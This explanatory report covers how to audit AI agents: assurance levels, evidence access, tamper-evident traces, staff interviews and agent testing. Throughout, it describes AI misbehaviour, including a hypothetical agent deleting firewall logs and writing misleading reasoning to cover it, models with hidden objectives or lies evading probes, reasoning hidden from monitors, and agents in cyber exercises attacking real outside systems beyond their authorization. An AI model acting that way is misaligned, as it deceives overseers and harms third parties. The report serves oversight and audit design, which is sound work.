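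Some general principles are more useful. Those in the companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment and resilience to attack. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its job. The update agent would have failed on this principle whatever its developer had promised. To apply it consistently, an auditor would still have to make it more precise, for example by requiring the company to remove any permission an agent has not used for 90 days.

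According to Krywko, no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. Agreement may take time, because the Center for Democracy and Technology finds little consensus even about which risks matter most. Companies may also learn to satisfy the wording of fixed criteria without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues would set durable goals, let the detailed methods change, and allow auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

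For now, the best approach is probably to use the developer's framework as a minimum and report separately on whether that framework is strict enough. In the update agent's case, the auditor might conclude that the developer followed its access policy and that the policy was too weak. Developers might dislike the second conclusion, but without it they could pass an audit by promising little.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

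Auditors can put very different amounts of work into answering the same question. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Scope | Access and duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Advised use |
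|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Use of several versions of the system, plus some internal documents; a few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says, including that it has disclosed the relevant systems | The minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices | Partial access to the models' internals, records, interviews with staff; at least several months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
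| AAL-3, high | In principle, everything the company does | Full access to the models, with authority to examine any system or decision; several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Early trials at the most advanced developers |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including the hardware | Several independent teams with full access and short-notice inspections; continuous | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or break well-studied encryption | Research and later trials; perhaps, one day, checking international agreements |

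Suppose a company claims that none of its agents can write to the firewall logs. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the company's description of its agents' permissions and try to make one agent delete a log. If the description were wrong about another agent, the auditor would probably not find out. At AAL-2, the auditor would check the actual permissions of a sample of agents, ask engineers how they grant access in practice, and confirm that the tested system matched the one in use. This could expose careless record-keeping, but a company determined to hide an agent could probably keep it out of the sample.

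An AAL-3 auditor would track changes in permissions over several years and could examine any agent without a new agreement. Hiding an agent would then require tampering with the monitoring. An AAL-4 auditor would plan for such tampering. Several teams would check one another's work and test the hardware for signs of interference. AAL-1 and AAL-2 are mainly useful for finding mistakes, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also meant to catch deliberate deception.

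Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors worked out common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

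The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised do not fit neatly into this scale. Dario Amodei said that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. These terms sound close to AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor also has authority to examine anything and must be funded by a source other than the company. An evaluator paid by Anthropic who sees only what the risk teams see would therefore fall short of AAL-3, even after three years inside the company.

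### Arguments about the scale

The main argument for a scale is that people otherwise read too much into the word "audit". A developer could spend three weeks and $300,000 on an AAL-1 audit, then announce that outsiders had audited its agents. A hospital deciding whether to buy those agents might assume that the auditors had searched the whole company for problems. Financial auditors have long had this problem, because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud. If the audit report states the level, the hospital can at least see that the auditors largely took the company's statements at face value.

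A scale of assurance levels also makes it possible to match audit resources to the harm a system could do. Requiring AAL-3 for every agent would waste scarce experts' time on systems that can do little harm, while a single easy standard would be too weak for the most dangerous ones.

One objection is that the levels combine things that can vary separately, such as access, time, breadth and resistance to deception. An audit team with full access to a model for two weeks would exceed AAL-1 in access but fall short of AAL-2 in time. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead classifies outside assessments by several distinctions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would choose a mix of assessments according to how close a model is to dangerous capabilities, where the company deploys it, what expertise the company has in-house,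 and which risks are of concern. This approach is more flexible, but it gives a developer more room to choose a light mix and describe it as appropriate. A sensible compromise would be to state the level and list where the audit went above or below it.

The top of the scale is also largely untested. Brundage and colleagues describe their levels as preliminary sketches, and nobody yet knows how often an AAL-3 audit would catch a concealed agent. More access may not help enough if the tests are poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about settings outside the test. An auditor with years of access could still be wrong about how an agent will behave in a new job.

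Brundage, the lead author, also has a stake in the idea. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the nonprofit he co-founded, which aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. His stake is a reason to treat the cost estimates and the optimistic dates with some care, but not much of a reason to reject the scale, which is useful mainly because it makes auditors admit what they have taken on trust.

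Auditors of other kinds of company information use only two levels of assurance, "limited" and "reasonable", and under some of their standards, AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit. Two levels would be easier for the public to remember, but they would hide the difference between AAL-3 and AAL-4. That difference could matter a great deal if governments ever relied on audits to check whether a rival country was keeping an agreement.

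### When an audit expires

Four kinds of change can make an audit conclusion void even if the company still follows the same policies:

- A new model version may respond differently to the same request. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three could arrive between one annual audit and the next.
- A new tool gives the agent new ways to cause harm. If the update agent could send email, it could leak the firewall logs as well as delete them.
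- Wider permissions can do the same without any new tool. An agent that could safely write files in a test folder may be dangerous when it can write to live systems.
- More agents can overwhelm the people who watch them. Ten agents that can message one another form 45 possible pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500.

Brundage and colleagues want the company to warn the auditor of planned changes to anything a conclusion depends on, such as the model version or safety settings. After an important change, the auditor would suspend or downgrade the conclusion until a review. Aviation works somewhat like this, since a company must seek a revised approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies change their systems far more often, and there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new audit. The developer would never have a valid audit if every edited instruction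 voided it, but if only a new model did, the update agent could gain access to the whole network without anyone checking.

The choice between annual, event-triggered and continuous audits depends on what the auditor is checking. Annual audits are predictable and give the auditor time to conduct interviews and closely examine company decision-making, which usually changes slowly. They work badly for checking an agent's behaviour, because the agent may change greatly within a year.

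Event-triggered audits follow a new release, an incident or some other important change. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audit, say that a rapid review can provide limited assurance in six to eight weeks. That is up to half the time between major model releases, so the auditor of a new model might finish when its replacement is nearly ready. These audits also depend on the developer telling the auditor about changes, and a developer under pressure to launch could persuade itself that a new tool is too minor to mention.

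With continuous auditing, software checks the system constantly and could alert the auditor within minutes if an agent gained access to the firewall logs. This closes most of the gap between audits, at least for anything software can measure, but it is expensive to set up. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) warns that frequent checks add cost, delay and noise, and recommends light checks for informal office agents and stricter ones for agents that do engineering, legal or financial work. If the checker is itself an AI agent, it also has to be audited, because its own model and tools can change.

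An audit requires more than a stream of data from the system. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) points out that someone must still select the claim, check that the evidence is recent and relevant, and apply a threshold. For example, software that records every permission change would not reveal that managers had stopped reading the requests they approve.

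The three schedules work best together. An auditor could examine company decision-making once a year, test agents again after important changes, and monitor permissions continuously. Reusing old findings can reduce the work of repeat testing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes how practitioners wanted to save successful attacks and rerun them as the system changed, as software engineers do with tests for old bugs. It also recommends recording which versions of the system and the auditing tools produced each result. Once an auditor had found the request that made the update agent delete its logs, the developer could run that request against every new version. Passing would show that the old problem had not returned, but the auditor would still have to look for new ones.

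### A scope statement for 1,000 coding agents

Suppose a frontier developer runs 1,000 coding agents internally on an unreleased model. The agents write, test and submit changes to the software behind the company's products. The company says that its agents "cannot change live software without human approval". Its auditor might propose the following scope statement.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, an engineer approved every change that an agent made to live software, before it took effect, as version 4 of the company's agent policy requires |
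| In scope | All 1,000 agents; their model, instructions, tools and accounts; messages between agents; monitoring and shutdown; the security of the agents' machines; the managers who grant permissions |
| Exclusions | The public chatbot, which has its own audit; the model's knowledge of biology, which specialists are testing; the physical security of data centres, which the auditor lacks the expertise to judge |
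| Criteria | The agent policy; the published safety framework; least privilege; a requirement, set by the auditor, that staff can stop every agent within ten minutes |
| Level | AAL-2, with four months of work |
| Taken on trust | The company's list of agents is complete, the samples are representative, and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor |
| Triggers for a full new audit | A new model; the first tool that lets agents act outside the company's network; a serious incident |
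| Triggers for a partial review | Any new permission to change live software, logs or passwords; more than 1,250 agents; a new way for agents to message one another; any change to the approval or shutdown system |

The main claim covers only approvals, so the auditor would write similar claims for the other layers. One might be that no agent could read the passwords for live systems during the same three months. The records would support the main claim even if an engineer approved a change without reading it. To check for this, the auditor could add a question about how long engineers spent on each approval, or plant a harmless but obvious error in some changes and count how many engineers noticed it.

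The auditor should group the 1,000 agents by their permissions, examine every agent in the most powerful group, and take samples from the rest, rather than pick 50 at random from all 1,000. If only five agents had permission to put changes straight into live software, a random sample of 50 would miss all five about 77% of the time.

Each exclusion needs a stated reason and an explanation of how it limits the audit's conclusions. Because this audit leaves out the physical security of the data centres, the auditor can't conclude that the model is safe from theft. The company could get a specialist to cover that area, but it should not describe this audit as covering all of the company's security.

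The limit of 1,250 agents is a judgment, and the auditor might reasonably have chosen 1,100 or 1,500. It is more important that both sides choose the limit before anyone wants to exceed it. The partial reviews would start with the saved tests and concentrate on whatever had changed. For example, if the company added 300 agents with the same permissions as the existing ones, the auditor might only need to repeat the shutdown drill and check whether engineers could keep up with the extra approvals.

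The scope would be different if the company had bought its model from another developer. Brundage and colleagues designed their scale for developers and argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it uses. The deployer's auditor could still examine the permissions, approvals and shutdown procedure, but would have to rely on the developer's audit for the model and name that audit in the scope statement. The contract would also need to require the supplier to report any change to the model, because otherwise the deployer might not know that its own audit had expired.

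## The evidence auditors need and the access it takes

The developer of the 1,000 coding agents holds nearly all the evidence about them. Its servers store the approvals, its engineers know which rules people follow in practice, and nobody can query its unreleased model without its permission. The auditor therefore has to negotiate access to evidence as well as the scope of the audit. An auditor who gets only one kind of evidence can usually check only a small part of a claim.

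### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What an auditor can establish with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | What an agent received, which commands it issued and in what order | Why the model chose those commands; anything the logging system missed |
| Permission and identity records | What each agent's account could do on a given date, and who allowed it | Whether the agent used the permission, or somebody else used the account |
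| Monitoring alerts and their handling | Whether the monitor flagged an event, and how soon a person acted | How many events the monitor missed |
| Training and test records | What the developer rewarded, which tests it ran and what it knew before release | How the agent behaves in jobs unlike the tests |
| Incident files | What the company knew about past failures and what it changed | Failures that nobody noticed or wrote down |
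| Staff interviews | How people really work, and which records to ask for | Whether the account is accurate, unless a record confirms it |
| The auditor's own queries | How the system responds to requests that the company didn't choose | How often the same thing happens in real use |

Suppose the auditor of the update agent wants to know how the firewall logs disappeared. The permission records show that the agent's account could write to those logs from March onwards. The trace contains the insider's request and the delete command. The alert queue shows that the monitoring software flagged the deletion within a minute, but nobody opened the alert until the next day. An engineer explains in an interview that the same alert goes off 400 times a day, mostly for harmless reasons, so the staff have stopped reading it. The auditor might never have worked this out from the records alone, but should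 still check the engineer's explanation against the alert counts before including it in a report.

Traces have the same limit as the emails in Zhao's example, because a thousand traces without a delete command establish little unless the auditor knows that none are missing. An alert queue contains only what the monitor flagged, so to estimate what it missed, the auditor has to stage harmless violations and count how many trigger alerts. Incident files are even more selective, because somebody had to notice the event, think it important and write it down.

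To check some claims, an auditor needs records from before the agent was finished. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess whether its training had encouraged models to work covertly against their developers' intentions. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo gets selected training data, records of how staff intervened in training, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. An auditor who only questioned the finished model might find that it behaved well without knowing whether training had taught it to behave well or merely to avoid getting caught.

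### What makes a trace usable

A trace with thousands of steps can still be useless if the important one is missing. A complete trace also identifies the model version and the standing instructions, and the set of traces should include runs that failed or were cancelled. An auditor can test for completeness by comparing records from two separate systems. If the company's network executed 10,412 commands from the agents' accounts in March and the traces contain only 10,380, the company needs to explain the missing 32. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the outside researchers in the Hugging Face investigation received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

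To isolate the logs from the agent, as the six cyber agencies recommend, a separate system can write the trace through an account that the agent can't use. Ideally, the staff who run the agent should be unable to alter the trace either. A company can also add a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from some data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. The system calculates the hash of each new entry from that entry and the previous hash:

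hash of entry 50 = H(entry 50, hash of entry 49)

Here H is the function that calculates the code. If someone later edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the company should also send the latest hash to the auditor every day. The auditor can't reconstruct the log from the hash, so the contents stay confidential, but the auditor can detect any later change to the entries it covers. A hash chain can't reveal actions the system never logged.

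When a system has several agents, the auditor must be able to follow an instruction from one to the next. If the second agent in a patching job deletes the logs, its trace contains an instruction from the first, but the auditor also needs to know where that instruction came from. Each message should therefore identify its sender, recipient and task, and the earlier message that prompted it, so that the auditor can work back to the employee who typed the request. If both agents use the same account, the network's records won't show which one deleted the logs.

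Finally, the company has to keep the traces long enough. If it deletes them after 30 days, an auditor who starts in April can check very little of a claim about January to March. Keeping everything for years costs money and leaves customers' private data in storage. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full traces until the audit ends, keep anything connected with an incident for longer, and afterwards keep only the commands and hashes. The company should also stop all routine deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, because it may take weeks to find out which traces matter.

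Even good traces may be too long for people to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face researchers delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, and that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Auditors who use AI agents this way should have people read a random sample of the same traces to estimate how much the agents miss.

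### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence than recorded actions

Many traces include reasoning text, in which the model works through a problem before it acts. But the model generates this text the same way it generates everything else, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that led to the action. The update agent could write that it was removing old files to free up disk space and then delete the firewall logs to hide what it had done. The delete command is better evidence because it affected another system, which can keep its own record.

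Incriminating reasoning deserves more weight than innocent reasoning. If an agent writes that it should delete the logs before anybody notices, the auditor has a very strong lead, but an agent may have the same aim without writing it down. Training can make this worse. If a developer penalizes a model for writing about bad plans, the model might learn to carry them out without writing about them.

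Reasoning text may also become less useful to auditors. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI has since dismissed, says he warned for months that developers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). One concern is "neuralese", reasoning that a model does in internal numbers instead of words, which an auditor can't simply read. OpenAI agrees that the whole industry, itself included, must commit to keeping models' reasoning monitorable. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

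Recorded actions don't show why an agent acted. An agent that deletes a log, for example, may have misunderstood the request. The auditor can establish what happened from the actions, look for a possible explanation in the reasoning text, and test that explanation by running the job again with one thing changed. If the agent still deletes the log when the disk is nearly empty, it probably wasn't trying to free up space.

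### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A language model passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the model computes its output from the last layer's activations. People classify an auditor's access to a model by how much of this process the auditor can see.

- With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, as a customer would.
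- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the internal numbers, such as the probability the model gave to each word.
- With white-box access, the auditor sees all the activations and usually the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.

These terms cover only the model, so Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see the company's governance records and how it allocates computing power. They propose giving auditors more access at higher assurance levels.

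Casper and colleagues argued against purely black-box audits in their 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If an agent deletes logs only when a request contains a certain phrase, and nobody thinks to try that phrase, the tests will miss the behaviour. An auditor who can look inside the model might find it without guessing the phrase. Cen and Alur, also in 2024, called black-box access a necessary minimum, which is compatible with the view that it is insufficient.

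An experiment from 2025 supports Casper's side. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team limited to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, did not. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped. If the training data helped most, a developer could give auditors much of the benefit without showing them the weights. The model in the game did have a hidden objective, so the result also doesn't indicate how often the same methods would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

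### How far data and computing power can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of resource helps an auditor. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do the auditing. They varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points.

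| Audit task | Models under audit | Queries | Size of the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect an answer that the developer swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | More access |
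| Detect a lie | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approved 70% of applicants from one group and 55% from the other, the gap would be 0.15. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and internal access does little to make up for a small sample. In this example, an auditor who compared 50 applicants from each group would typically miss the true gap by about 0.1, and one who compared two from each would miss it by nearly 0.5.

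In the second task, the auditor sends the model one input, and a dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a different one. An insurer could do this by quoting the auditor the price for a similar customer in a richer part of town. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

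When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no prediction, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over the other settings, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains more information about which input the model received. These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so even with full access the typical probe would often have been wrong. The simulated developer swapped the input but did not forge any of the internal numbers, which a more determined developer might also do.

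In the third task, the probe had to decide whether a language model's reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues used models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from an existing dataset in which the models were told to deceive the user about simple true-or-false statements. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

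#### The exchange rate

The paper's most useful idea is that an auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another. P(a, n, p) is the best score a probe achieved with access level a, n queries and p parameters. Combinations with the same P form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. The auditor could accept either a point on the curve with little access and many queries or one with more access and fewer queries. The slope of the curve shows how much of one resource is needed to replace a given amount of the other.

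For detecting lies, more data almost made up for a lack of access to the model's internal layers. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.92 for one with 100 transcripts and a single internal layer. A probe with both the larger set of transcripts and the internal layer scored 0.98. How well data substituted for access depended on the model, and on Mistral extra data could make up for the missing layers. With only the reply text, scores ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule that gave auditors enough access for one model might give them too little for another.

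For swapped answers, no amount of data raised the score above guessing at the lowest level of access. For fairness, the auditor could give up access to the internal layers with almost no loss. Goyal and colleagues suggest using such results in negotiations. If a developer refused to reveal a model's internals but offered more queries or computing power instead, the auditor would know whether the offer made up for the missing access on the task in question.

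#### Limits as a guide to agents

The classifiers in two of the tasks take five numbers and return a yes or no. They have no tools, accounts or memory, and they don't interact with other agents. An exchange rate measured on them is unlikely to apply to a system that deletes files. The language models are much closer to the ones inside real agents, but the task was to judge single replies, not long sequences of actions.

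The probes were also trained on examples with known answers, and an auditor looking for covert behaviour in a new agent will have few of those. Probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new ones. When models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to 0.5. Adding more transcripts often lowered scores on new kinds of lies slightly, perhaps because the probe learned details peculiar to the lies in its training data. The 0.98 result is therefore far too optimistic for audits, where the lies that matter most are the ones nobody has seen before.

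Some of the charts also plot the best of the 64 runs, selected by its score on the test questions, which overstates how well the probes perform. But better auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources. The finding that the value of access depends heavily on the task matters more than the exact figures.

The biggest limitation for audits of agents is that Goyal and colleagues varied access only to the model, though they say others could extend the method to logs and documentation. A list of the update agent's permissions would have helped auditors more than access to every layer of its model, and would have exposed fewer of the developer's secrets. Until someone runs experiments with such records, auditors of agents should probably argue first for complete traces and permission records, and ask for the model's internals when the claim is about deception or hidden objectives.

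### Why developers refuse access, and what might satisfy them

Developers usually object on grounds of trade secrets, privacy or security, and these objections have some merit. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even an ordinary API to work out a model's properties, extract its training data or train a rival model on its answers. Traces can contain customers' emails and files, and a laptop holding an unreleased model's weights would be a target for theft.

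Developers' trade secrets are often also evidence that auditors need. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, details of how a developer rewards its agents in training are commercially valuable and are also some of the best evidence of what the developer taught them.

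Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarize it for the auditor. This is a weaker solution because the auditor has to trust the summary, but the auditor could ask to see a few randomly chosen originals as a check. Privacy is probably the easiest problem to solve. The company can replace each customer's name with a code and use the same code throughout, so the auditor can still follow one person's request from agent to agent.

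Some of the other measures under discussion would do more damage. Reuters reports that they included having the company's employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban seems reasonable, though it could limit how many companies can be audited while there are so few evaluators. But an employee watching the evaluators could learn which problems they were looking into and which colleagues had helped them.

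There are no agreed standards for any of this, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced its first embedded evaluator (CNBC, 2026), so OpenAI's arrangements are an early test. In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site workplace, settling disputes and cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the outside evaluators can see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems.

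The terms vary a good deal. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and may set its own priorities within that run. In October, METR had proposed a broader assessment in which outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. According to Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four has access to OpenAI's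 internal Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work.

This is far more than a customer could see but less than an employee sees. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

The rules on secrecy are better than the rules on access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Auditors could reasonably insist on the same rule for evidence that a company refuses to show them. If the report lists each refusal next to the conclusion it weakens, refusing at least has a consequence for the company. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors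 publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, provided the contract sets a deadline.

### Whether staff can speak candidly

An interview is most valuable when an employee reveals something the company would rather keep quiet. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether employees can safely give that help.

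OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak, who had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR. He believes the reason was his warnings about monitoring what agents think. Wang wrote that the reason OpenAI gave her was her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove.

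OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in their public letter. The company also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can do little to check either account.

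Both accounts could be partly true, since a person whose job is to talk to outsiders might well break a confidentiality rule while doing it. What the remaining staff believe matters almost as much to an auditor. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This is secondhand, but if it is even roughly right, an auditor who interviewed OpenAI's staff that month and heard no complaints would have learned very little.

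OpenAI's policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation and affirms employees' right to report to government agencies. A private auditor is not a government agency, so the audit contract should give interviews the same protection and list in advance what staff may discuss. Without such a list, employees can't tell whether an answer is permitted or a leak, so their safest course is to say as little as possible.

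The November agreements clarify the rules but may discourage the most useful conversations. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report that managers were ignoring alerts would therefore have to let the company know she wanted to talk. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but this doesn't help an employee who needs to stay anonymous.

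Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is easier to defend, because employees can be wrong and auditors shouldn't publish rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

It would be better for the auditor to choose whom to interview, partly at random. If the auditor speaks privately to 40 of a team's 200 engineers, managers can't easily tell which of them mentioned the ignored alerts. But if only one engineer could have known a particular fact, repeating it would identify her, so the auditor should look for that fact in the alert records and cite those instead.

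## Testing a single agent

An auditor can learn from records and interviews how an agent behaved in the jobs it was given, but has to run the agent to learn how it would behave in others. The auditor first writes down what the agent is authorized to do and checks that its permissions match. The auditor then gives the agent realistic tasks, looks for actions outside the authorization, and tests whether staff can notice and stop it. These runs are repeated often enough to estimate a failure rate. A mistake in the early steps can invalidate all the later ones, and experienced testers made several such mistakes in the summer of 2026.

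### Authorization, permissions and instructions

An agent's authorization is what the company has decided to let it do, its permissions are what its account can technically do, and its instructions are what somebody told it to do. The auditor should list all three side by side, as in this example for the software-updating agent.

| Action | Does the company authorize it? | Can the account do it? | Do the instructions cover it? |
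|---|---|---|---|
| Install an approved patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart a machine during office hours | Only if a person approves | Yes, without approval | Yes, including the need for approval |
| Delete firewall logs | No | Yes | No |
| Download new tools from the internet | Nobody has decided | Yes | No |

The only safeguard on restarts is that the agent follows its instructions. The company has to fill in the cell for downloads before the auditor runs the first test. Otherwise, if the agent downloads something during testing, the company can say that it would have allowed this all along.

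AISI ran into this problem in July 2026, when some agents in a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network took action against real people and organizations. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, AISI meant to authorize attacks only inside the simulated network. The task prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. But AISI had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and it didn't explicitly tell them how they could use it. This hardly excuses attacks on outsiders, but an auditor in that position should report two findings, one about the agents' actions and one about the instructions.

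To check permissions, the auditor should log in with the agent's account, on the machine where the agent runs, and try a harmless version of each action. Reading the settings isn't enough. Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models, told agents in one exercise that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Anthropic found a similar error behind four incidents with its own models, all in tests that one outside partner had built. Trying to open a public web page from inside the test environment would probably have exposed the internet connection.

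A wrong starting position can also change what a test measures. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI exercise in which the models had to take over a simulated company network. A setup error started them further inside the network than the researchers intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end. These results are strong evidence of what the models can do once inside such a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can get in.

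### Choosing the tasks

The auditor should take most of the tasks from the agent's real work, with the same tools, messy files and vague requests. Some tasks should include an opportunity to do something forbidden. For the update agent, one task might involve a nearly full disk, with firewall logs taking up most of the space. OpenAI tests its models in simulated browsing and office settings for unauthorized transactions, data loss, excessive access and attempts to get around controls. That list would be a reasonable starting point for most office agents.

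Auditors should include a few tasks that are impossible to finish within the rules. An agent that can do its job properly has little reason to break the rules, so easy tasks may reveal nothing. AISI believes that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. In its July exercise, it accidentally misconfigured some prompts, and the agents given them thought they could not succeed without going out of scope. The error does not fully explain why agents went out of scope, because some did so even when they had the instructions they needed. Auditors should report the results of impossible tasks separately, since few ordinary jobs are like them.

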